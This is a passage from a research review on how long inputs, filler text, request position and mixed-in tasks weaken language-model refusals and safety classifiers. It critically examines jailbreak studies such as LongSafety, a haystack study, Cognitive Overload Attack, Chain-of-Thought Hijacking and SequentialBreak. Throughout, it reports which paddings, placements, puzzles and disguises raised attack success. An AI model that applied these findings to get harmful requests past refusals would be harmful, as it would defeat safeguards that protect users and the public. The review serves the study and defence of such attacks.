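In tests of safety classifiers, *LongGuard* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of dilution, the shrinking share of the input that is unsafe. Over the range of lengths tested, recall fell by 18 points when copies of the unsafe text filled the whole input, and by 51 points when the unsafe text was padded with neutral text. Neither the haystack study nor LongSafety's length test has a similar control.

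Longer inputs do not push refusals in the same direction in every model. When Hadeliya and colleagues added random text to agent tasks, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast less often, while GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

### What the shape of the curve implies

Safety for the GPT models in LongSafety dropped with the first added text and then leveled off, so difficulty with long inputs is an unlikely cause. Five hundred words fill about half a percent of GPT-4o's context window. A more likely cause is something that changes as soon as a document appears, such as the shift from answering a question to working on a text. On-topic text might also prompt the model to use harmful knowledge it already has. Lu and colleagues describe an instruction about cyberattacks that GPT-4o mini refused when there was no document. When the instruction came with a document on the subject, the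 model listed attack methods that the document did not mention.

Dilution can also produce a step. A 20-word instruction is all of the input on its own, 4% of it with 500 words of text, and 0.25% with 8,000. If safety depended directly on the instruction's share of the input, almost all of the decline would come with the first 500 words, and the curve would look flat after that. Adding 500 words of unrelated text would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it would reduce the instruction's share by the same amount without bringing up the topic.

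Input length could cause a steady decline like that of the Llama-3.1 models, but so could growing distance or accumulating on-topic text. One reason to suspect length is that Llama-3.1-8B, whose safety kept declining, also lost more ability than GPT-4o as inputs grew. In Du and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy on every task as the filler grew, while GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. Two models are too few to establish a link, but the pattern fits a general weakness with long inputs that also affects refusals.

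A flat curve can mean that length has no effect, or that the model refuses so consistently on short inputs that the effect doesn't show. Suppose that, in every model, going from 500 to 32,000 tokens divides the odds of a refusal by six. If a model refuses 75% of requests at 500 tokens, its odds fall from 3:1 to 1:2 and its refusal rate falls to 33%. If it refuses 99.5%, its odds fall from 199:1 to about 33:1, but its refusal rate falls only to 97%. On 80 requests, the second drop would be about two responses, too few to distinguish from no change.

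This matters for reading results on newer models, many of which start near 100%. When Fu and colleagues stated harmful requests outright, the average safety ratio across 15 models was still 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000, although Gemini-3-flash fell to 72% and then 55%. The high rate is useful to someone deploying one of the stable models, but it is less informative about whether length weakens the model's refusals at all, because the effect might appear only with requests that are harder to judge.

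In Kim and colleagues' tests with the adversarial instruction, attack success typically rose at short lengths, fell as the input grew further and rose again near the maximum length. Testing a model with this pattern at only two lengths could show an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on the lengths chosen.

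## Irrelevant filler compared with text on the request's topic

A document that accompanies a harmful request makes the input longer and usually covers the same subject as the request. To separate the effects of length and topic, researchers keep the length of the added text constant and vary its topic. Two studies compared related with unrelated text, and in both, the related text weakened safety more. A third study found that even meaningless filler can get models to comply, but all of its filler tests also used an instruction designed to weaken refusals.

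### Four conditions at matched lengths

Lu and colleagues took 400 random cases from LongSafety and tested each instruction in four conditions:

- alone;
- with words drawn at random from a large vocabulary;
- with a document from a different category of safety issue;
- with its original document.

For each instruction, the three kinds of added text were the same length. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

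All four models were least safe with the original document. Random words and documents on other subjects gave similar safety rates, so it made little difference whether unrelated text was readable. The kind of text mattered a lot for the GPT models and much less for the Llama models.

The unrelated documents came from the same benchmark, so they also dealt with sensitive subjects. A question about drug dealing might have come with an article on gender bias. The extra harm from the original document therefore depends on its material matching the request, not just on the material being sensitive.

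LongSafety requires both responses to a long input to be safe. If Lu and colleagues applied this rule to all three kinds of added text, it can't explain why the original document did the most harm.

Some of the relevance effect may come from tasks that stop making sense when the document changes. About 23% of LongSafety's instructions ask for a summary or a rewrite. A model asked to rewrite an article so that it justifies all wars can't do much harm if the article is a list of random words. GPT-4o gave unsafe results in about 60% of cases on the full benchmark. If the summary and rewrite tasks fail at that same rate, and all of them became safe with unrelated text, its safety rate would rise by about 14 points (0.23 × 0.60). Results for question-answering tasks alone would be less affected.

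Selecting risky instructions also biases the results toward showing a relevance effect, because an instruction chosen for going wrong with one document will probably go wrong less often with another.

Random words seem to have caused most of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate. On the full benchmark, the rate was 61 points lower with the original document than without it. If the 400 cases resemble the rest, and the three kinds of text gave similar rates, most of this drop must also have occurred with random words. The two-response rule could explain about 19 of those points, which still leaves a large effect from text with no topic. Llama-3.1-70B's safety rate fell about 30 points, from 55.6% to 25.9%, but the rule could explain 25 of them, so that model provides little evidence either way.

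### On-topic passages and web code

Shah and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with clearly harmful requests from HarmBench. They added either passages on the request's topic or unrelated HTML (the code behind web pages) at several input lengths. The HTML raised attack success much less than the passages did.

The HTML and the passages differed in more than topic. The HTML was code, while the passages were prose in an educational or factual style, written by Llama-3.1-8B itself. A better control would be passages by the same model, in the same style, on an unrelated subject. Without it, the comparison can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of format.

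Shah and colleagues found that the kind of text mattered a lot for Llama-3.1-8B, while Lu and colleagues found that it mattered little. One possible reason is that LongSafety counts any unsafe response, while Shah and colleagues counted only fulfilled requests. Random text might lead the model to write something slightly unsafe instead of refusing, but not to give a useful answer to a request for malware. The requests also differed, and many LongSafety instructions ask for biased or misleading writing that almost any model can produce. Testing both sets of requests with both kinds of unrelated text would show which difference matters.

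### Meaningless text and repeated examples

Kim and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with several kinds of harmless filler, including essays by Paul Graham, lorem ipsum placeholder text, ordinary question-and-answer pairs, and a single harmless pair repeated many times.

The table shows attack success on their 50 harmful requests. Every input it covers, including those without filler, opened with an adversarial instruction.

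| Model | No filler | Essays, 8,000 tokens | Essays, 128,000 tokens | Lorem ipsum, 8,000 tokens | Lorem ipsum, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 22% | 9% | 19% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 44% | 0% | 21% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 91% | 15% | 56% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 2% | 68% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 29% | 9% | 4% | 7% |

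The increase for Llama-3.1-70B, from 3% to 91% with harmless essays, is far too large to be chance. But the table doesn't support the conclusion that length is the main factor. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 15% of requests after essays and 95% after lorem ipsum, though both fillers are harmless and unrelated to the requests. Essays also lowered attack success against Qwen2.5-14B at both lengths shown. With Gemini-1.5-Pro's safety filters off, attack success rose from 16% without essays to a peak of 49%, then fell below 1% as Kim and colleagues added more.

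The question-and-answer pairs are even stronger evidence against length as the main cause. A single harmless pair, averaging about 250 tokens, raised attack success against Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. With 128 pairs, or about 32,000 tokens, attack success was 1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that examples make a model more inclined to answer, whether or not the examples are harmful.

Repeating a single harmless pair also worked on some models. Attack success against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2% with no examples to 26% with one copy and 36% with 16 copies, then fell to 1% with 512. Attack success against Qwen2.5-72B never went above 8%, about the same as its rate without examples. Results varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because each run repeated a different example.

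The scoring may overstate how much harm these answers could do. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. An answer that accepted the request but had no practical use could therefore count as a success.

None of these experiments tests harmless filler by itself, which would require combining it with a neutral instruction. Kim and colleagues used harmless filler only with the adversarial instruction. They used the neutral instruction either with harmful examples or with no added text, so the only inputs with no harmful material besides the request had no filler.

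### Filler without an adversarial instruction

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested something close to this missing combination. The study is mainly about images, but in one condition neutral filler text comes before the request, with no image and no jailbreak instruction. It covers 17 open models that accept both images and text, five of them tested with reasoning mode both on and off, making 22 settings. Each setting received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, all from the public benchmark OR-Bench.

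With the filler, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose in 12 settings, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. On average, it rose by about 1.5 points. It fell by more than two points in only three settings, and the largest drop was 12 points, in MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused, without → with filler | Harmless requests refused, without → with filler |
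|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 90.7% | 4.5% → 29.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 77.1% → 85.4% | 12.9% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 98.6% → 99.8% | 81.4% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 86.3% | 40.0% → 43.5% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% → 89.1% | 22.9% → 20.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 93.9% → 81.8% | 43.6% → 16.3% |

The harmless requests show whether a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply more or less willing to answer in general. Zhang and colleagues measure this willingness with a threshold shift:

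shift = ½ × [z(H₁) − z(H₀) + z(F₁) − z(F₀)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Subscript 0 means without the added input and subscript 1 means with it, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A positive shift means the model refuses more across both sets. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, the shift is −0.73, because its refusals fell for both kinds of request. For Gemma-3-12B, the shift is +0.87, because it refused more harmful requests with the filler but also more than six times as many harmless ones as without it.

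In a second run, Zhang and colleagues varied the filler's length from about 200 to 4,200 tokens, depending on the model. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, the shift was −0.66 with 254 tokens and −0.78 with 4,017. For Gemma-3-12B, it was +0.85 with 260 tokens and +0.91 with 1,037. Short filler had almost the full effect in both models, though in opposite directions.

These inputs are much shorter than the longest ones in Kim and colleagues' tests, but the ranges overlap. With 4,000 tokens of essays and the adversarial instruction, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 86% of requests. Neutral filler alone had a much smaller effect in all 22 settings. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that the instruction was necessary, but it's a good reason not to apply Kim and colleagues' figures to ordinary long inputs. Most of the newer models Fu and colleagues tested also stayed safe when a request was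 stated in full within long background text.

### Why related text might weaken refusals

Lu and colleagues suggest that a document on a harmful subject activates related knowledge that the model would otherwise withhold. In one of their cases, Llama-3.1-8B refused to help with fake news when given only the instruction, but when a document containing several fake stories was added, it gave detailed tips that weren't in the document. If so, related text should weaken safety more than unrelated text of the same length, and a few relevant paragraphs should be enough. Both predictions hold for the GPT models in LongSafety. The explanation doesn't cover random words, which appear to have weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safety without bringing up any subject.

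The cases also don't show that the document activated the model's knowledge, because a model that stops refusing for any reason has to answer from what it knows. Researchers could test this idea on a model with no refusal training. If related text made its harmful answers more detailed or accurate, the text would be activating knowledge as well as affecting refusals.

Related text may also make a request look legitimate. A question about poisons seems more like schoolwork when it accompanies a chapter on toxicology. The haystack study's passages had an educational or factual tone, and the sources for LongSafety's documents included news articles and research papers. If looking legitimate is what weakens refusals, a neutral chapter should weaken them more than an equally long text that celebrates poisoning. The same chapter should also make models less likely to refuse harmless questions that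 sound dangerous. Neither LongSafety's four-condition test nor the haystack comparison varied the tone or included such questions.

Kim and colleagues found some indirect evidence for the legitimacy explanation. One harmless question-and-answer pair raised attack success against Llama-3.1-70B to 83%, compared with only 47% for one harmful pair. The harmless pair may have made the whole input look less suspicious. But lorem ipsum, which doesn't give a request a legitimate purpose, raised attack success against the same model to 95% at 128,000 tokens.

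Shah and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to what a language model computes next. They hypothesize that related text draws attention away from the harmful request, while unrelated text gets little attention and so leaves refusals intact. Their comparison with HTML confirms the behavior they wanted to explain, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism because they didn't measure attention.

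Measurements in safety classifiers support part of this hypothesis. In *LongGuard*, the attention that six classifiers gave to an unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the harmless text around it grew from 250 words to 32,000. Making selected parts of the classifiers attend eight times as strongly to the passage raised recall by 6.4 points, so attention affects the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that relative attention to harmful words fell similarly in a model that answers requests as harmless reasoning text grew longer.

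The same measurements cast doubt on the idea that unrelated text gets little attention. Half of *LongGuard*'s padded inputs used randomly chosen encyclopedia text, and half used text similar to the unsafe passage. Average attention to the passage fell by a factor of three. If the random text had taken no attention from the passage, the average could have fallen by a factor of two at most, even if the similar text had taken all of the passage's attention. The random text must therefore have drawn attention away too, assuming the attention figures cover both halves equally. Shah and colleagues' hypothesis may still hold for models that answer requests, which can process filler differently from classifiers.

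Loss of attention also doesn't explain why the GPT models' safety rates in LongSafety barely changed between 500 and 8,000 words, since more text should have drawn away more attention. It doesn't explain the 12 settings in which neutral filler made models refuse harmful requests more often, either.

In LongSafety, random words did less harm than an ordinary document on the request's topic. This contradicts the simple form of another explanation, that safety training covers mostly short, ordinary inputs and refusals become unreliable whenever an input looks unusual. If that were so, the strangest text would do the most harm. The haystack comparison points the same way, since a harmful request followed by a page of unrelated HTML is not typical training data.

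Some of the evidence better fits a narrower claim, that safety training may protect against some kinds of input but not others. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. After tuning, it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained the Llama 3 models against attacks that use many harmful examples, which may explain the reversal. However, the low success rate of attacks with harmless examples before tuning isn't evidence of a safeguard, because a model at that stage may fail to answer the question at all.

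Zhang and colleagues' results with images also show that unusual inputs don't always weaken refusals. A blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In two settings, text filler with the same number of tokens as the image had the opposite effect. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on, for example, refused less with the blank image (a shift of −0.56) and more with the text filler (+0.41).

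## Where in the input the request stands

In tests on several models from 2024, a harmful request succeeded more often when it came before a long text than after it. Results for a request in the middle are mixed, partly because some models overlook it there.

### Lost in the middle

The first research on position tested how well models find facts, rather than how they respond to harmful requests. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage and kept the question in place. Models were most accurate when the passage was at the start or end of the input, and least accurate when it was in the middle. When the passage was in the worst positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with 20 or 30 passages than with none.

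The size and shape of this effect vary with the model, the input length and the task. In *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end of the input. In the longest inputs, they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

The effect has also shrunk. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and 500 English questions. The gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. The second gap could easily be chance. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues filled the input with randomly chosen documents, while Liu and colleagues used passages a search system had ranked most relevant to the question.

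A harmful request, however, is a task rather than a fact to look up. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a task's position by placing one of 50 school mathematics problems in the middle or at the end of inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. When the rest of the input was ordinary prose, three of the five models in their first round did about as well in both positions. When the rest was other, unanswered problems, all four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end. The first five models had often solved the wrong problem. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

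### Moving a harmful request through 20,000 tokens

In their haystack study, Shah and colleagues ran the corresponding test with harmful requests. They kept the on-topic text at 20,000 tokens and placed the request at the start, the end or points in between.

Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled the most requests when they came at the start of the input. It refused more often and fulfilled fewer as the request moved toward the end. Qwen2.5-7B also fulfilled more requests at the start than at the end, but it fulfilled the fewest when the request was a quarter to halfway through the text. It also refused least often at those positions.

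The test used 80 requests, so small differences between neighboring positions may be due to chance. The overall direction is more reliable than the exact shape of either curve. The wording also changed slightly with position, because the sentence containing the request had to refer to the text above it, below it or on both sides. Position therefore wasn't quite the only difference, though the change in wording probably matters little.

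Shah and colleagues give two incompatible explanations for the low attack success at the end: models give less priority to late instructions, or late requests trigger refusals more effectively. The Llama results favor the second explanation. A model that gave late requests less priority would be unlikely to refuse them, yet Llama refused them most often.

### How an overlooked request affects the scores

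Shah and colleagues suggest that Qwen missed many of the requests in the middle of the input. A model neither refuses nor fulfills a request it misses, so both the refusal rate and the attack success rate fall. A missed request therefore counts as a safety failure on the first measure and a safe outcome on the second.

Suppose a model notices a share *n* of the harmful requests and refuses a share *r* of those it notices. Of the noticed requests that it doesn't refuse, it fulfills a share *h*. Then

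refusal rate = n × r

attack success rate = n × (1 − r) × h

The table shows 100 invented requests to a model that refuses 60% of the requests it notices and fulfills 75% of the rest.

| Outcome | Notices every request | Notices half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuses | 60 | 30 |
| Fulfills the request | 30 | 15 |
| Tries but gives a useless answer | 10 | 5 |
| Overlooks the request | 0 | 50 |

The model treats the requests it notices exactly as before, even though its refusal rate falls from 60% to 30% and the attack success rate falls from 30% to 15%. A reader could mistake the first drop for a weaker safeguard and the second for a safer model.

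The ratio of fulfilled to refused requests helps to distinguish overlooking from a change in refusal. It equals (1 − r) × h / r, which doesn't depend on the share of requests noticed. In the example, it is one to two in both columns. If the ratio changes with position, overlooking can't be the whole explanation.

Overlooking alone therefore can't explain the Llama results. As the request moved toward the end of the input, Llama refused it more often and fulfilled it less often, whereas overlooking would have moved both rates in the same direction. Qwen also refused more and fulfilled less when the request came last than when it came first, so the same reasoning applies. Both models evidently became more likely to refuse a request they had noticed, or less able to fulfill it.

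Qwen does seem to overlook requests in the middle of the input, and there is independent evidence that it misses tasks there. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems surrounded by other text. With 32,000 tokens of ordinary prose, its accuracy was 29 points lower when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. With 8,000 tokens of solved problems, its accuracy fell from 90% to 4%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end restored its accuracy at 8,000 tokens, so the model could still do the mathematics.

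The prose result is the closer comparison, since the haystack text contained no competing problems. A better control would put harmless questions at the same positions in that text.

### The same goal before and after other material

Shah and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o agent that operates a web browser. Its input contained a goal, a list of possible actions, a description of the current page, a record of earlier steps and an example. They put a harmful goal before or after the rest of the input, which they kept the same.

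The agent carried out more harmful goals when the goal came first, both when it was stated directly and when it was combined with several kinds of jailbreak. Every comparison used the same agent and tasks, so the agreement across jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it may seem.

This test shows that position can matter even without a long passage about the harmful topic, since most of the material between the goal and the reply was technical. But the comparison included no harmless goals, so GPT-4o may complete more tasks of any kind when the goal comes first.

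LongSafety, by Lu and colleagues, gives two examples from other models. Claude-3.5-haiku was asked to write an essay blaming China for the spread of COVID-19, and Llama-3.1-70B was asked how an arms dealer could smuggle weapons. Both models complied when the instruction came before the document and refused when it came after. Llama opened its answer with a disclaimer that the advice was hypothetical.

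Each model wrote an answer to its instruction, so neither had overlooked it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the long document distracted the models from the instruction's harmfulness.

Lu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often position changes the outcome. The published scores do limit how much a model's safety rates for the two placements can differ. Claude-3.5-haiku responded safely in both placements in 77.7% of cases and unsafely in at least one in the other 22.3%, so its two rates can differ by at most 22.3 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the limit is 74.1 points, which is too high to rule out a large effect.

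### Harmful passages do most damage in the middle

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found a different pattern. They asked six models to translate inputs of about 500 tokens, each containing one hateful passage and four harmless ones. They placed each of 94 hateful passages in each of the five positions in turn, and two people judged every response.

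The four models with stronger safeguards gave harmful translations most often when the hateful passage was in the middle of the input. Llama 3 8B did so in 80% of cases when the passage was third, and Llama 2 7B in 51% when it was fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo did so least often when the passage came last.

The two models with weaker safeguards, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced less harmful output when the request was in the middle of the input than when it was at the start. Chu and colleagues read the responses and found that these models had left the middle passage out of the translation rather than refusing.

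These results match the haystack study's for the end of the input, which was relatively safe in both. They differ for the start, where a hateful passage did less damage here than one in the middle. An important difference between the tests is that Chu and colleagues made a harmless request, to translate a text, and the harm was in the material, whereas in the haystack study the request itself was harmful. Chu and colleagues also used inputs about 40 times shorter and mostly older models.

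Their results are therefore evidence against a general rule that models miss harmful text most easily at the start of the input. They don't contradict the narrower finding that a harmful request succeeds more often when placed before a long text than after it.

### Distance from the reply

Shah and colleagues propose two causes for the difference between requests at the start and requests at the end. The first is that a language model tends to give more weight to nearby tokens when it generates text. A request at the end is next to the reply, while one at the start is thousands of tokens away.

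These models process text from left to right. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that text after a request therefore can't change how the model represents the request itself. It can only change what comes later, including the state from which the model starts its reply. Suppose a model detects that a request is harmful when the request arrives alone. If a document follows the request, the model's representation of the request stays the same, including any sign that the request is harmful. If the model then fails to refuse, that information must not have affected the reply enough.

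A document placed before the request can change how the model represents the request, for instance by making it look like part of a school assignment. But the reply starts right after the request, so no text in between weakens the request's influence.

*MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, offers some evidence that distance matters. In one of its tasks, models fill blanks in a document by choosing from a list of sentences. Moving the instructions and the list closer to a blank raised accuracy on that blank and lowered it on distant ones.

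Distance alone can't explain the haystack results, however. It should make a model worse at following a request as well as worse at refusing it, yet Llama and Qwen both fulfilled the most requests when the requests came at the start of the input, where the distance was greatest. Distance could explain this only if it weakens refusals more than it weakens the model's ability to carry out the task.

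There is also evidence that models don't always favor the last instruction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of contradictory instructions. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

These conflicts involved short inputs and mostly harmless choices, such as a file's format. Still, they suggest that models may treat the opening instruction as the main task, which would explain why a harmful request can remain effective at the start of a long message. They also suggest that the position effect could change if the request and the document arrived in separate messages.

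Another possibility is that the architecture causes the preference for certain positions. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that models favor the start and end of an input even before training. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. This could help explain why Qwen fulfilled more requests from the start than from the middle. It doesn't explain why refusals were weaker at the start than at the end, since an advantage for early text should help the model notice harm there too.

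Training can also reduce such a bias. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers depended on short segments within texts 4,000 to 32,000 tokens long. The training largely removed the model's difficulty using information in the middle of long texts.

### Training on requests followed directly by refusals

Shah and colleagues propose safety training itself as the second cause. In training, refusals directly follow harmful requests, so a model may learn to refuse mainly when a harmful request comes immediately before its reply.

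Distance between a request and the answer could weaken refusals more than task-following if a model has had less practice refusing distant requests than following them. General training can include many harmless tasks in which a long document stands between the instruction and the answer, while safety training may include few such examples.

In *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), researchers trained a model to reject harmful instructions inside documents, normally placing them in the middle. The model rejected 92.6% of the instructions at the start of a document, 91.2% in the middle and 93.4% at the end. Safety training can therefore make refusals almost equally reliable in all three positions.

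The same result also raises a problem for the training explanation. The model learned to reject instructions in the middle and did just as well at the start and end, so its refusals didn't depend on the position it had seen in training. If this is typical, ordinary safety training should carry over to distant requests better than the haystack results suggest. But the model in *Identify, Classify, Act* learned to distrust instructions in outside material, while the haystack requests came from the user, whom a model normally obeys.

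Researchers could test the training explanation by training two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, harmless documents and refusals. The document would come before the request in the first copy's training inputs and after it in the second's. If the explanation is right, the second copy should refuse much more reliably than the first when a harmful request comes at the start of the input. Because both copies would train on inputs of the same length, a difference between them couldn't come from length alone.

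### What better reading would change

The models in the haystack position test, the browser comparison and the two LongSafety cases all date from 2024. Most newer models refuse plainly stated requests so consistently that changing a request's position does little to lower their refusal rates. Fu and colleagues also found that GPT-oss-120b's safety varied little with the position of scattered pieces that implied a harmful aim.

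Newer models should also overlook fewer requests in the middle, at least when the surrounding text is ordinary prose. That would raise refusal rates there, but it could also increase harm. In the invented example above, a model that noticed every request instead of half would refuse 60% of requests instead of 30%, but its attack success rate would also rise from 15% to 30%. To keep the attack success rate at 15%, it would have to refuse 80% of the requests it noticed, up from 60%.

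## Harmful requests mixed with other tasks

A long document gives a model more to read. In another group of studies, the material around the harmful request gives the model more to do, such as puzzles to solve, questions to answer or a story to write. Researchers have combined this work with the request in three ways:

- The model completes demanding tasks first and reaches the harmful request afterward.
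- The harmful request is one item in a list or story whose other items are harmless.
- The model handles the harmful request and a harmless task together in one answer, an arrangement known as task concurrency.

A common explanation is overload, meaning that the other tasks use up a limited capacity the model needs to recognize harm and refuse. If so, hard tasks should weaken refusals more than easy tasks of the same length and appearance. But most of the experiments change difficulty, length and wording at once.

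### Borrowing from cognitive load theory

*Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi, 2024) draws on cognitive load theory from psychology, which holds that people learn and reason poorly when a task demands more than their working memory can hold. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load comes from irrelevant information or poor presentation, and germane load is the effort that goes into learning itself.

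Psychologists sometimes measure cognitive load by giving a person two tasks at once. As the first becomes more demanding, performance on the second falls. Upadhayay and colleagues adapted this method by having a model complete one or more load tasks, such as writing out numbers in words, before it answered a question. They scored only the answer. They raised the load by adding more of these tasks, and they disguised the question so that the model had to decode it.

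They first checked the method on harmless questions. When models wrote code to draw an owl or a unicorn, the drawings got worse as the load rose. On 100 questions from a chatbot benchmark, average scores also fell from one level to the next (p = 0.0048).

The added tasks clearly hurt performance, but not necessarily because a limited capacity ran out. Upadhayay and colleagues measure extraneous load partly by how much irrelevant text the model writes before its answer, so a higher load also means a longer text. Du and colleagues found that length alone lowers accuracy, even when the added text is blank space.

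### Unsafe answers at each level of load

The attack replaced the harmless question with a harmful one, using 232 questions from one public set and 100 from another, JailbreakBench. Each question started at the first load level and moved up until a judge model labeled an answer unsafe. On the larger set, Gemini 1.0 Pro eventually gave an unsafe answer to 75% of the questions, GPT-4 to 91% and Claude 3 Opus to all of them.

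Upadhayay and colleagues present attack success as rising with load, but their totals are cumulative, so they can't decrease, and each new level gives the attack another chance to succeed. The table shows the number of questions on which the attack first succeeded at each level. The last column shows the numbers expected if each attempt had a 35% chance of success regardless of load.

| Load level | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3-70B | Constant 35% chance |
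|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 115 | 31 | 62 | 81 |
| 2 | 49 | 40 | 73 | 53 |
| 3 | 21 | 70 | 33 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 23 | 22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The constant chance gives about 215 successes, the same as Llama-3-70B's actual total, and nearly matches the model's counts from the third level on. Repeated attempts alone could therefore produce most of the Llama curve.

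This doesn't rule out an effect of load. The higher levels were tested only on questions that had failed at the lower ones. Those questions were probably harder, so a constant success rate on them could hide a growing effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro's counts look more like a real increase, at least up to the third level. Some questions also went through the levels several times in different paraphrases, which makes the counts even harder to interpret. Testing every question at every level would avoid these problems.

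The levels that lead to unsafe answers also differ between the two question sets. GPT-4 gave 115 unsafe answers at the first level on the larger set but none at the first two levels on JailbreakBench. At the fifth level, it gave none on the larger set and 12 on JailbreakBench. If the amount of load were the main cause, the same levels should work on both sets.

Upadhayay and colleagues also didn't test the disguised question without the load tasks, so the disguise may account for much of the attack's success. They acknowledge that some paraphrases made the questions harmless and that results varied considerably with the choice of judge. They didn't check how well the models did the load tasks, and a model that skipped them or did them badly may not have been under much load.

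Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the original load tasks, perhaps because it had spare capacity or because it recognized the meaning of the disguised question. It could read reversed text accurately and decode the original disguise. Upadhayay and colleagues then found new combinations by trial and error, with a new disguise for the question, and these succeeded on 53% of the JailbreakBench questions.

### Long harmless reasoning before the request

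Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a hard puzzle makes them produce a lot of text. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tested 100 harmful requests placed after harmless puzzles. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% with o4-mini, 100% with Grok 3 Mini and 94% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These were leading reasoning models in 2025, but newer ones have replaced them.

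The success rates combine the effects of long reasoning, rewording and repeated search. A second model wrote the inputs, recast each request in the terms of the puzzle, and revised its attempts after seeing whether the target model refused.

A simpler pilot test varied the length of the reasoning more directly. The open model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when its reasoning was cut to almost nothing, 51% with its usual reasoning and 80% when the input encouraged it to reason for longer. But in a test of the full attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests, success was 72% at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These differences are well within the margin of error, so they don't show success rising steadily with effort. The effort setting also doesn't strictly control how much the model writes.

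The same study found a signal inside Qwen3-14B that has a causal role in refusal. The researchers calculated this "refusal direction" as the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

They then cut text from the middle of a long puzzle solution to create versions of about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the solution got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The puzzle was the same throughout, so a harder problem can't explain the decline. The researchers call this refusal dilution and link it to the loss of attention to the harmful words. The ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle's wording fell from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens to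 0.158 at 4,000.

This is the best evidence here for separating the effects of length and difficulty, and it supports length as the explanation. But it measures an internal signal, not the share of harmful requests the model would fulfill.

Short reasoning may also affect refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that keeping the reasoning text fixed made the decision to refuse or comply much more consistent. In models trained to imitate a larger one, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. A puzzle might therefore weaken refusal by making the model start by solving the puzzle instead of considering whether to help.

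### A harmful item in a list or story

In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024) put one harmful request in a series of harmless ones, using a list of questions, an unfinished dialogue or a game with several levels. They tested 100 requests on six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with two other models as judges. The attack had high success rates in all three settings against every model.

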